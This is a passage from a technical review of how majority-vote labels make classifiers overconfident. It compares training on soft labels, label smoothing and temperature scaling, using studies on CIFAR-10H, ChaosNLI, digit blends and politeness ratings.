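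Which of the two methods works better also depends on how noisy the task is. Voting loses little when most items are close to an even split, because it averages away much of the chance variation. It loses more when most items are clear, since few votes are then close enough to help locate the boundary.

### Tests on bird photographs, everyday objects and digits

Cheng and colleagues checked these predictions on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Each photograph has labels from 39 online workers. The researchers used an existing image network to reduce each photograph to 25 numbers, trained both kinds of classifier on the answers of 1 to 35 workers, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They compared the classifiers' probabilities with the workers' vote shares, not with the birds' true species. Both classifiers became more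 accurate as the number of workers grew, but the one trained on all the answers was more accurate and better calibrated.

The researchers also used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labeled each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. The two methods hardly differed on this dataset, because more than 80 percent of the photographs had unanimous labels. The methods did differ when the researchers tested only 441 photographs on which at most 90 percent of annotators agreed. Averages over a whole dataset can therefore hide an effect that occurs only on its ambiguous items.

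A third experiment used the 60,000 photographs of the original CIFAR-10 collection and simulated annotators whose answers came from a neural network. Training on all the answers produced fewer errors than training on majority labels or on the output of two more complex ways of combining votes. This evidence is weaker because the simulated annotators followed exactly the model that the classifier assumed, and because the experiment measured errors rather than calibration.

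Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, come closer to isolating the effect of the vote. They collected about six new judgments per image for a set of handwritten digits and artificial blends of two digits. They trained the same networks on either the vote shares or the majority labels from these judgments, so the favored digit was the same in both cases. They kept the networks small to prevent them from memorizing the images.

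For the blended images that divided the annotators, networks trained on majority labels gave the correct digit, as defined by the labels, an average probability of 73 percent, compared with 61 percent for networks trained on soft labels. The soft-label networks were also closer to the annotators' answers on these images, so their lower confidence was not just excessive caution. For images on which all annotators agreed, the averages were 92 percent with majority labels and 89 percent with soft labels. The vote thus had the largest effect where the theory predicts it, although small images of digits are much simpler than comments or medical scans.

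### What the forced choice hides

Keeping every answer solves the problem only if the answers themselves reflect people's doubt. Suppose that ten annotators look at the same blurred photograph and each thinks it 60 percent likely to show a cat. What they record depends on how they convert this belief into an answer:

| The ten annotators | Recorded answers, cat to dog | Soft label for cat | Same person repeats the answer |
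|---|---|---|---|
| All are certain of cat | 10 to 0 | 100% | always |
| All are 60% sure and give the likelier answer | 10 to 0 | 100% | always |
| All are 60% sure and say cat six times in ten | 6 to 4 on average | 60% on average | 52% of the time |
| Six are certain of cat, four of dog | 6 to 4 | 60% | always |

The first two groups leave identical records, so any method that uses only the recorded answers must assign both the same level of doubt. That level will be wrong for at least one group, whether the method weights the annotators, combines their answers or trains on every answer. Telling the groups apart requires more information, such as a confidence rating, an "unsure" option or later discovery of what the photograph showed.

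In the second group, every annotator picks the more likely label, so all ten answer "cat" for a photograph at 51 percent and none do for one at 49 percent. The majority label approaches this same result as a panel grows, so dropping the official vote changes nothing.

In the third group, doubt turns into disagreement, which a soft label can record. A single round of ten answers is only a rough guide to that doubt, since it splits exactly 6 to 4 only about a quarter of the time. Members of the fourth group never change their answers. The repeat-labeling study by Abercrombie and colleagues showed that real annotators are somewhere between these two groups.

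The example of the ten annotators is deliberately extreme because they all hold exactly the same belief. If beliefs varied around an average of 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 84 percent of annotators would favor "cat", and the votes would reflect some doubt. But the amount would depend on how much annotators differ from one another, not on how unsure each of them is.

Pavlovic and colleagues found signs of hidden doubt in real labels. For each digit from 0 to 9, their annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the image showed it. For the blended images, an average of 42 percent of annotators answered "unsure" for at least one digit, compared with 14 percent for ordinary handwriting. On some images, all the annotators chose the same digit, which produced a soft label of 100 percent, but a few of them still answered "unsure". A forced choice would have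 erased these "unsure" answers. The study cannot measure the effect of a forced choice because it had no comparison group that had to pick a single digit. Counting "unsure" as half a yes instead of a full one made little difference to the trained networks.

### When agreement justifies more certainty

A model that gives the blurred photograph a 100 percent chance of showing a cat correctly predicts the second group's answers, but its probability is 40 points higher than any member of the group would give. The model may also be overconfident about whether the animal is a cat, depending on where the annotators' beliefs come from.

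Suppose each annotator had separate evidence and was right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. If cats and dogs were equally common, ten answers of "cat" would raise the odds of a cat to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. But all ten annotators are looking at the same blurred photograph. If it misleads one of them, it probably misleads them all, so ten matching answers may provide little more evidence than one. The probability of a cat given ten matching answers can therefore be anywhere from 60 to 98 percent, depending on how independent the annotators' errors are.

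*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well votes indicate the right answer in 39 human-labeled datasets with reference answers. The vote share, used as a probability, was usually too low, with an average calibration error of about 12 points. Independent mistakes would produce such underestimates. If five annotators are each right 80 percent of the time, a four-to-one vote is right about 98 percent of the time, but the vote share is only 80 percent. The majority label, which amounts to 100 percent, is then closer to the true probability than the soft label of 80 percent.

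Dawid and Skene's method had the opposite fault in the tests by Singer and colleagues, where it was too confident. The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, so shared misunderstandings could explain the overconfidence. On 800 sentence pairs with ten human judgments each, the calibration error was 16.9 points for vote shares and 6.8 for Dawid and Skene's method. When eleven language models labeled the same pairs, the error was 1.5 points for vote shares and 8.9 for Dawid and Skene's method. One possible reason for the reversal is that language models tend to make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement less informative.

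These results weaken the case against the vote when questions have a factual answer and annotators' errors are fairly independent. They matter less for offensive language because, although the 39 datasets include toxicity labels, a "reference answer" about toxicity is itself somebody's judgment.

### How training turns one answer into certainty

The classifier trained on one label per tweet learned to predict 60 percent because it couldn't tell the 10,000 tweets apart. A large neural network can tell them apart, for instance by an unusual spelling or a username. It can then give nearly 100 percent to the 6,000 tweets labeled "offensive" and nearly zero to the other 4,000. This lowers the average training loss, which is 0.67 for a classifier that gives every tweet 60 percent but 0.01 for one that gives each tweet's recorded label 99 percent.

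Training usually goes through the same data many times, in passes called epochs. On each pass, a tweet labeled "offensive" has its score for that label raised in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network already gives to "offensive". The value of 1 − q is 0.40 when q is 60 percent and 0.01 when q is 99 percent, but it never reaches zero. Twenty passes over one person's answer push the score in the same way as one pass over matching answers from twenty people.

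With a soft label of 0.6, training pushes the predicted probability q in proportion to 0.6 − q. The push stops at 60 percent and reverses above that, so a network that memorizes the soft label memorizes the uncertainty too. Memorizing the separate answers has the same effect if the network sees the same tweet with conflicting labels. The risk of false certainty is therefore greatest when each item has only one yes-or-no label, whether it came from a vote or a single annotator.

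*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes the same contrast in general terms. When each input has one fixed label, training keeps raising the scores even after the model classifies every training item correctly. When the labels vary, training spreads the probability over all the answers that occur. This is a mathematical observation in a largely philosophical paper, which does not measure the effect in practice.

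Networks can memorize labels that follow no pattern. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they can reach nearly perfect accuracy on their training data even when a substantial share of the labels is random.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (Mandal, Lin and Srikant, 2024) studies a network with one hidden layer that sorts items into two classes. Training on soft labels and training on hard labels move the weights in the same direction. A small movement is enough to produce the moderate scores that fit soft labels. Hard labels require a much larger movement because no finite score can produce an output of exactly 0 or 1.

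The proofs allow the weights to move a distance of 1 when training on soft labels. For single labels, the distance allowed depends on how cleanly the classes separate and on the target loss. With a separation margin of 0.1 and a target loss of 0.01, it is about 113. These distances are sufficient for the proofs, but the weights in a real network might not need to move as far.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, a network with four hidden units reached 95.6 percent accuracy with soft labels and 88.8 percent with single labels. With eight units, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point. But the soft labels came from a larger network, not from people, and in the proofs they never exceed 73 percent. Mandal and colleagues also measured accuracy, not calibration. Their work supports the explanation of why single labels lead to large weights, but it doesn't show that human vote shares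 make a network's confidence more accurate.

### From memorized labels to new items

High confidence on training items does no harm if a network is less confident on new ones. A network that had memorized 10,000 tweets could in principle still assign a label only 60 percent probability on a new tweet of the same kind. To show that training causes overconfidence, one has to show that the inflated scores carry over to new items.

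*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that training on one label per item can produce overconfidence without a vote, even in a simple model that cannot memorize its data. The labels are drawn at random from a logistic model, and the classifier fitted to them has the same form as that model. On new items, the classifier is still overconfident at every level above 50 percent. The excess is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of training items, which were 100 and 2,000 in one simulation.

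This happens because the classifier fits some of the chance variation in its training labels. Its weight vector is too long and points slightly away from the true direction, so part of every score reflects accidents of the training set that don't recur in new items. More data or a penalty on large weights reduces the error. Bai and colleagues constructed a different response curve for which the fitted model is sometimes underconfident, so the effect doesn't hold for all classifiers.

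This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a classifier trained on all the answers is calibrated, because they keep the number of weights fixed while the number of items grows without limit, and the excess confidence then vanishes. In their bird experiment, a classifier with 25 features was trained on at most 108 photographs. Some of its overconfidence probably came from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset, so the vote may not explain all of the measured gap between the two methods.

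Less is known about how large networks that have memorized their labels behave on new items. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained separate networks on the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training images, whose labels they had memorized, but gave substantially different answers on new ones. When such networks give conflicting answers, high confidence cannot be justified for all of them. Random labels are an extreme case, however, because real labels contain patterns that networks can learn.

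Pavlovic and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real labels. On disputed images, networks trained on majority labels varied more from one training run to the next than networks trained on soft labels. A single network's confidence on an ambiguous item may therefore depend partly on the random numbers it started from.

### How the steps reinforce one another

Voting also makes it easier for training to inflate the scores. Suppose instead that one random person labels each tweet, and that the tweets range gradually from clearly harmless to clearly offensive. Near the boundary, similar tweets get different labels. A simple classifier cannot fit all of these labels, so any increase in its scores lowers the loss on some tweets but raises it on others. The loss is therefore lowest at moderate scores.

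Most of these conflicts disappear if 101 people vote on each tweet, or if all annotators hold much the same view and report only the more likely answer. Once a single boundary separates all the "offensive" labels from the others, doubling the weights always lowers the loss. Bai and colleagues note that the weights then grow without limit during training and the outputs approach 0 or 1. Cheng and colleagues describe the same problem with votes on easy tasks, where there may be no best set of weights if the classifier can fit the labels perfectly.

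In this situation the model's confidence depends on when the programmer stops the training, or on how strongly a penalty holds the weights down, and no longer on the labels. Programmers commonly watch the loss on a separate validation set and stop when it begins to rise. In experiments by Singh and colleagues on photographs, sentence inference and politeness, this loss started to rise earlier with majority labels than with soft labels, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting to the voted answers. The best settings allowed 10 to 15 passes through the data for majority labels and 15 to 20 for soft labels. Two teams with the same majority labels could therefore produce models with quite different levels of confidence because one team trained for longer.

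## Soft labels, tested on images and sentence inference

If majority labels make a network more certain than its annotators were, the obvious remedy is to train it on their vote shares instead. This remedy needs testing because a network could reproduce the vote shares of its training items and still be too sure about new ones. Researchers have tested it mostly on small photographs and pairs of sentences, because somebody has paid to collect dozens of answers per item for these materials. They usually compare the network's probabilities with the spread of human answers to new items, rather than with a factual answer.

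### One photograph, two targets

Suppose that three of five annotators call a blurred photograph a cat and two call it a dog. The network's raw scores are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which softmax turns into probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. The training program subtracts the target from these probabilities and moves each score by the difference, in the direction that makes the difference smaller. (A real program moves the weights that produce the scores, usually in much smaller steps.)

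With the majority label as the target, (1, 0), the score for "cat" rises by 0.12 and the score for "dog" falls by 0.12, so the confidence in "cat" goes up to 90 percent. With the soft label, (0.6, 0.4), the score for "cat" falls by 0.28, the score for "dog" rises by 0.28, and the confidence drops to 81 percent. Repeating the step gives these results:

| Steps | Target (1, 0): confidence in "cat" | Loss | Target (0.6, 0.4): confidence in "cat" | Loss |
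|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.13 | 88% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 81% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.06 | 62% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.67 |

The two loss columns are not comparable because the soft-label loss includes the entropy of a 60–40 split, which is 0.67. Subtracting this entropy leaves the KL divergence, which falls from 0.25 to almost zero in ten steps.

### Softening every label equally

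Label smoothing can soften an item's only label without more annotators. It takes a fraction α of the probability from the chosen label and spreads it equally over all K possible answers. The chosen label's target becomes 1 − α + α/K, and every other answer's target becomes α/K. With two answers and α = 0.2, the target (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.1).

This prevents the network from pushing its scores up without limit, and it requires no extra labeling. But it softens every label by the same amount. To give the blurred photograph its correct 60–40 target, α would have to be 0.8, and then a sharp photograph that everyone calls a cat would also get 60–40. Smoothing can therefore lower a model's average confidence, but it adds no information about which items are ambiguous. An experiment that compares soft labels only with majority labels cannot show whether the human answers helped or whether any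 softening would have worked as well.

### Fifty answers for each photograph

Most later work starts from CIFAR-10H, the dataset that Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They had 2,571 online workers each label 200 photographs by clicking one of ten categories, which produced about 51 answers for each of 10,000 photographs. The researchers chose photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, partly because people disagree too rarely about sharp ones.

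The researchers trained eight kinds of image network on these photographs, once with the vote shares and once with the dataset's original single labels. On 50,000 other photographs from the same collection, training with vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. On photographs of related but unfamiliar things, such as zebras that counted as horses, it raised accuracy from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. Cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, fell by a larger proportion, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. Both tests used one correct label per photograph, so the vote shares did more than help the networks imitate the annotators.

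On photographs held out from training, the soft-label networks were far less confident than the others when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. This is more useful than a general loss of confidence.

A second experiment tested whether the human answers mattered or only the softness. The researchers took networks that had already learned from 50,000 ordinary labels and trained them further on CIFAR-10H with different targets. One alternative gave all photographs in a category the same soft label, based on how often people confused that category with others. Another, called mixup, blends pairs of photographs and mixes their labels in the same proportion. The figures below are averages over the eight networks, calculated from the results in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, and lower is better:

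| Target in further training | Cross-entropy with human answers | With the original labels | With the labels of newly collected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| One soft label per category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Each photograph's vote shares | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| One answer drawn at random on each pass | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

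Networks trained on each photograph's vote shares matched people better than networks trained on category averages, so they learned something about individual photographs. Drawing a single answer afresh on each pass worked as well as using the shares, as expected if both methods move a network towards the same probabilities. In the middle column, the networks trained on single labels did slightly better on familiar photographs, where the labels were nearly always correct and the networks could safely be surer than people.

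Some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H must be error, because workers were told to be quick as well as accurate and typically spent about two seconds on a photograph. A network trained on soft labels therefore learns people's slips along with their doubts. The damage here is probably limited. Workers agreed with the original label 95 percent of the time on average, so even if every disagreement were a slip, a network that learned the shares would give the correct label for a typical clear photograph about 95 percent when it should be nearly 100. One slip moves a share by only two points with 51 answers but by 33 points with three, so careless answers are a more serious problem for the small panels that most projects use.

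### Asking each annotator for probabilities

If every annotator is 51 percent sure of the same category and clicks it, the vote shares don't show their doubt. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tried to capture this shared uncertainty by asking 248 people for probabilities on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, most of which had divided the earlier workers. Each participant named the likeliest category and its probability, could add a second category and its probability, and marked any categories that the photograph definitely did not show. If somebody gave "truck" 70 percent and "automobile" 20 percent, the researchers split the remaining 10 percent equally among the categories that person had not ruled out. They then averaged the labels of about six people per photograph and called the result CIFAR-10S.

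They trained three kinds of network on 7,000 photographs, of which 900 had the new labels and the rest kept their original single labels. The table compares several choices of label for those 900. The test used 3,000 other photographs with CIFAR-10H votes:

| Labels for the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy with vote shares | Calibration error against the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original single labels | 2.026 | 0.277 |
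| Equal probability for every category | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| Vote shares from about 51 people | 1.325 | 0.201 |
| Stated probabilities from about 6 people | 1.369 | 0.203 |

Six people's stated probabilities did about as well as 51 people's votes. More surprisingly, in the last column, so did labels that gave every answer equal probability. Most of these 900 photographs had divided people, so the network could learn even from those labels which photographs were ambiguous. Knowing which answers were plausible shows a benefit only in the middle column, where the comparison is with the full vote shares.

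It is less clear that the stated probabilities captured doubt that the votes had missed. The CIFAR-10H test cannot show this, because its vote shares miss the same doubt. Collins and colleagues also tested the networks against the stated probabilities for 100 held-out photographs, and the two kinds of soft label were again about equal (2.591 for stated probabilities and 2.558 for votes). When the networks trained on one person's label at a time, stated probabilities did better (2.355 against 2.459), but the margins of error overlapped. The researchers had also asked participants to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so an answer of 70 percent could describe someone's own doubt or their guess about a vote.

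Collecting probabilities took more time per photograph than collecting votes. A participant needed about 32 seconds and a CIFAR-10H worker needed 1.8, so six sets of probabilities took 192 seconds and 51 votes took 92. A shorter form that asked only for the most likely category and its probability would take six people an estimated 77 seconds in total, and labels built from that information worked nearly as well. Collins and colleagues think their method is most useful in fields such as medicine, where a project may have only one or two experts.

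The method also depends on people being able to express their uncertainty as a number. Pavlovic and colleagues considered people too poorly calibrated for that, so they offered "unsure" as an answer in their study of handwritten and blended digits. Collins and colleagues accept that people have such biases, but argue that forcing someone who is unsure to give a single answer makes the problem worse.

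### Better labels or softer labels

The first CIFAR-10H experiment changed both the softness of the labels and their source. One group of networks learned from 51 new answers per photograph, and the other learned from the old labels. If most of the new workers chose the correct label where the old one was wrong, the first group benefited from that correction, whether or not soft labels help.

Pavlovic and colleagues separated the effect of correcting the labels from the effect of softening them by adding a third group, which learned from the new majority label. Comparing this group with the old-label group measures the effect of correction, and comparing it with the vote-share group measures the effect of softening. The distinction matters most for the blended digits, because their old labels were probabilities that a network had generated, and people's majority answer differed from those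 labels on about a third of the images, compared with about 3 percent for ordinary handwriting.

Accuracy here means agreement with the new majority label. On blended digits that the annotators labeled unanimously, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, depending on the network, and softening them added 4 to 7. On disputed digits, which often had no clear majority label to correct towards, correction added only 1 to 4 points and softening added 4 to 6. For ordinary handwriting, almost all the improvement came from the soft labels, though some of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

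The effect on the networks' probabilities was larger. The table gives the KL divergence from the human answers for the most accurate of the three networks:

| Training target | Handwriting, unanimous | Handwriting, disputed | Blends, unanimous | Blends, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | 0.18 | 2.21 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
| New majority label | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| New soft label | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

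Once the labels were correct, soft labels made almost no difference on images that annotators agreed about. On images they disagreed about, soft labels cut the remaining divergence by about half or more.

Soft labels help only if they assign uncertainty to the images that people find ambiguous. The machine-made labels for the blended digits were also soft, but they produced the worst match with people. In one network, the correlation between confidence late in training and the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with machine-made labels.

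The test sets had only about 400 images each, and results on digits say little about how large the effect would be on language.

### Photographs, sentence pairs and politeness

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft ran the same comparison on three datasets. CIFAR-10H-Hard has 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, with a far higher share of disputed ones than the full set. ChaosNLI has 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 answers each. POPQUORN has 3,700 texts that annotators graded for politeness on five levels, with fewer than seven answers per text.

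The researchers used a large existing network, without training it further, to turn each item into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then trained a small network on the embeddings with either majority labels or soft labels, using ten different random starting points. The table gives averages over the ten runs, with the majority-label figure first in each pair and the soft-label figure second. The entropy correlations, which measure whether a model is less sure where people disagree more, come from the first version of *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025).

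| Dataset | KL divergence from human answers | Reduction | Agreement with the majority | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | 0.596, 0.406 | 32% | 78.5%, 78.1% | 0.353, 0.493 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.367, 0.319 | 13% | 51.8%, 55.3% | 0.130, 0.284 |
| POPQUORN | 0.430, 0.361 | 16% | 52.0%, 52.0% | 0.232, 0.286 |

Soft labels brought the model's predictions closer to human judgments on all three datasets, by statistically significant margins and without reducing its accuracy. But the improvement on the two language datasets was less than half of that on photographs, and the model's uncertainty there still tracked human disagreement only loosely.

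Part of each gap may come from the training settings rather than the labels. The researchers searched for the best settings separately for each kind of label, which is fair to both, but the chosen learning rates differed tenfold on every dataset. On the photographs, the model trained on majority labels had the higher learning rate, and its KL divergence varied more than three times as much between runs.

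The large network's frozen embeddings are a tighter limit. If they don't encode what makes a sentence pair ambiguous, the small network can't learn to detect the ambiguity, whatever labels it is trained on.

### Knowing which items are ambiguous

A model that can adjust all its weights does much better on the same sentence pairs. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) took DeBERTa, a language model already trained for sentence inference on large single-label datasets, and trained it further on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs. Even with majority labels, its entropy correlation on new pairs was 0.487, compared with the 0.284 that Singh and colleagues reached with soft labels. The model and training method can therefore matter more than the type of label.

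Soft labels raised this figure further, to 0.643. Kohli also ran the missing comparison with label smoothing, at five strengths from α = 0.05 to α = 0.5. All five gave correlations between 0.446 and 0.489, about the same as majority labels. To show why, the table splits the 467 test pairs into thirds by how much the 100 annotators disagreed:

| Training target | KL, clearest third | KL, middle third | KL, most disputed third | Entropy correlation | Calibration error against votes |
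|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.487 | 0.036 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 | 0.099 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.446 | 0.201 |
| Soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.098 |

Moderate smoothing was equally wrong on clear and disputed pairs. Strong smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed pairs, where a nearly even spread is a decent guess, but its error on the clearest pairs was more than double theirs. These differences don't show in the overall average, where smoothing closes more than half of the gap in KL divergence without human answers and so can look almost as good as collecting them. Rescaling the finished model's confidence with a single number didn't close the gap either.

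Majority labels do better in the last column, where Kohli scored the models against the majority answer. The model trained on majority labels was off by under four percentage points, and the soft-label model by almost ten. Baan and colleagues described the same conflict between standards, but with an oracle instead of trained models.

The soft-label model kept its lead when Kohli retrained it on the answers of 80 annotators per pair and tested it on the answers of the other 20, so the lead did not come entirely from testing the model on the answers it had trained on. Its entropy correlation fell to 0.577, compared with 0.425 for the majority-label model and 0.417 for the best smoothed model. The lead was larger with a second language model, RoBERTa-large, where the correlation was 0.615 with soft labels and at most 0.366 with any amount of smoothing. The study cannot rule out a difference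 between annotator pools, because all 100 people worked under the same instructions, which forced them to choose one of three answers.

### How many annotators are needed

Hardly any project can pay for 100 answers per item. Kohli drew smaller panels at random from the 100 and trained the model on their vote shares:

| Answers per training pair | KL divergence | Share of the full gain | Entropy correlation | Share of the full gain |
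|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label of 100 | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Three answers per item were enough for most of the gain in KL divergence, even though they give a very poor estimate of how people in general would answer any single item. If 80 percent of people would give one answer, three annotators all agree 52 percent of the time, and the "soft" label is then the same as a majority label. The model can still learn the right probability, as it can from one answer per item, because sampling errors average out over many similar items as long as the model does not memorize each one.

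Ranking items by ambiguity takes more answers. A panel's majority share stabilizes quickly, but its entropy also depends on how many people chose the less popular answers, which small panels often miss. The entropy of three people's answers correlated with that of all 100 at 0.44, compared with 0.74 for ten people and 0.85 for twenty. About ten answers per pair are therefore enough to match the overall spread of opinion, and 20 to 50 are enough for a system to pick out disputed cases, for instance to send them to a person.

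These thresholds apply to one task with three possible answers. Kohli repeated the test on 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Using three annotators again achieved most of the gain in KL divergence (90 percent) but less of the gain in entropy correlation (62 percent). The exact numbers vary by task, and Kohli expects only the pattern to carry over.

A small correction helps with small panels. Instead of using raw shares, the builder adds a fraction of a vote to every answer before dividing. If three annotators all say that the second sentence follows, the raw target is (1, 0, 0). Adding a third of a vote to each answer changes it to

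(3⅓, ⅓, ⅓) / 4 = (0.83, 0.08, 0.08).

Unlike label smoothing, this correction has less effect as votes accumulate, because a third of a vote matters less among 50 votes than among three. With ten annotators, it brought the KL divergence to 0.137, almost the same as with 100. It improved the entropy correlation less, and adding a whole vote to each answer worsened the results for panels of three.

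Kohli's results weaken the cost objection but don't remove it. The experiments kept the number of training pairs fixed, so they cannot show whether a limited budget is better spent on more pairs or on more answers per pair. The small-panel results also depended partly on larger panels, since the program used all 100 answers per pair on a separate set of pairs to decide which version of the model to keep.

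Singh and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that datasets with several answers per item are rare because the field has standardized on single labels, and that they could become normal if more projects asked for them. They improved results on POPQUORN with fewer than seven answers per text, and the digit study used about six per image.

Collecting more answers for ambiguous photographs than for clear ones could also save money. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30 percent of their photographs accounted for most of the human uncertainty. Ten answers for each of those and one for each of the rest would average 3.7 per photograph. However, it is difficult to identify the 30 percent beforehand. A builder who collected two answers for every item and asked for more only when they differed would mistake an item with an 80–20 split for a unanimous one 68 percent of the time.

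### Rating scales instead of yes or no

Another way to get more information from each annotator is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Many projects already do this, but they lose the extra information when they average the ratings or cut the scale at some point and store a yes or a no. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, attributes systematic miscalibration on subjective tasks to this step and proposes training on the full distribution of ratings. Across several such tasks, this brought models closer to the spread of human judgments and greatly reduced the need to correct their confidence afterwards, while predictive performance stayed competitive or improved.

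If five people rate a tweet's offensiveness from 0 to 4, ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as ratings of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, although the first group agrees on a mild judgment and the second is deeply divided. If every rating of 2 or more is then converted to "offensive", the first group's labels are unanimous, and the information that nobody in it felt strongly is lost.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes how to train on such data. Ratings of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 become the target (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0), which is a soft label with five answers. But ordinary cross-entropy ignores the order of the scale. Suppose one model predicts (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and another predicts (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.1). Each misplaces a tenth of the probability, the first by one step and the second by two, but cross-entropy scores them equally.

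Earth mover's distance corrects this by multiplying the misplaced probability by the number of steps it must move, which gives 0.1 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The paper combines this distance with a penalty for getting the average rating wrong, and proposes a version of cross-entropy that accounts for order.

As with a slider, a middle rating may mean "mildly offensive" or "I can't tell". People also use scales differently, so one person gives a 3 where another with the same opinion gives a 4. A model trained on the distribution of ratings will learn these habits as if they were differences of opinion.

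### When the ambiguous items are missing

Soft labels cannot help if the dataset builder has already discarded the ambiguous items. This can happen in adversarial data collection, where annotators try to write examples that a current model gets wrong. Strange or arguable examples also fool models, so projects usually keep an example only if several other people agree on its label.

In *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, Li and Michael (2022) tested whether models trained on adversarial data become overconfident. They trained RoBERTa-Large on about 940,000 ordinary sentence pairs, on about 163,000 adversarial pairs, or on both. Each training pair had a single label. They compared the three models' predictions with the 100 human answers for each ChaosNLI pair.

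The models were about equally accurate, but the one trained only on adversarial pairs was highly confident far more often. Its KL divergence from the human answers was higher overall and grew faster as people disagreed more. When its confidence was above 80 percent, it was significantly worse calibrated against a randomly drawn annotator on the SNLI half of the test pairs. The result on the MultiNLI half was borderline.

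The agreement filter is a plausible cause, because it removes the conflicting labels near the boundary that would otherwise keep a model's scores down. But Li and Michael point out other possible causes. The annotators may have written clear-cut examples because they wanted to be certain the model's answer was a mistake. Or the adversarial sentences may have been too different from the test sentences, although that would probably have lowered accuracy too.

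Adding the ordinary pairs to the training data removed the extra overconfidence. The ordinary pairs outnumbered the ambiguous ones almost six to one, so the experiment does not show how few would have been enough. But all three models were overconfident on ambiguous pairs, whether or not they were trained on ordinary pairs, and their uncertainty rose more slowly than people's as the pairs became more disputed.

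## Correcting confidence after training

Soft labels help only if the network is retrained, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible for a team that cannot change the model it uses. Rescaling the network's scores after training takes less compute and leaves the network unchanged. But rescaling also needs labels, and if those are majority labels, the model's confidence can match how often it agrees with the majority and still be too high for how often it agrees with individual annotators.

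### Dividing the scores by one number

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but far too confident. The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one positive number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. For a tweet with scores of 2 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive", the results are:

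| Temperature | Scores after division | Confidence in "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 0 | 98% |
| 0.62 | 3.23 and 0 | 96% |
| 1 (no change) | 2 and 0 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| 4.93 | 0.41 and 0 | 60% |

The highest score stays the highest at any temperature, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change. To choose T, the programmer sets aside labeled items the network has not trained on (the calibration set) and finds the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on them. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, this cut the calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. But each photograph had a single label, so the result shows only that the method works when the labels are the right standard.

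### How majority labels lower the temperature

Suppose the calibration set has 100 tweets, the model gives each one a score of 2 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive", and 60 percent of people find each one offensive. If one random person labels each tweet, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 60 percent, as in training, which requires a temperature of 4.93. If a very large panel votes on each tweet, all 100 labels will be "offensive". The loss is then 0.13 at a temperature of 1, 0.04 at 0.62 and 0.02 at 0.5, and it keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero.

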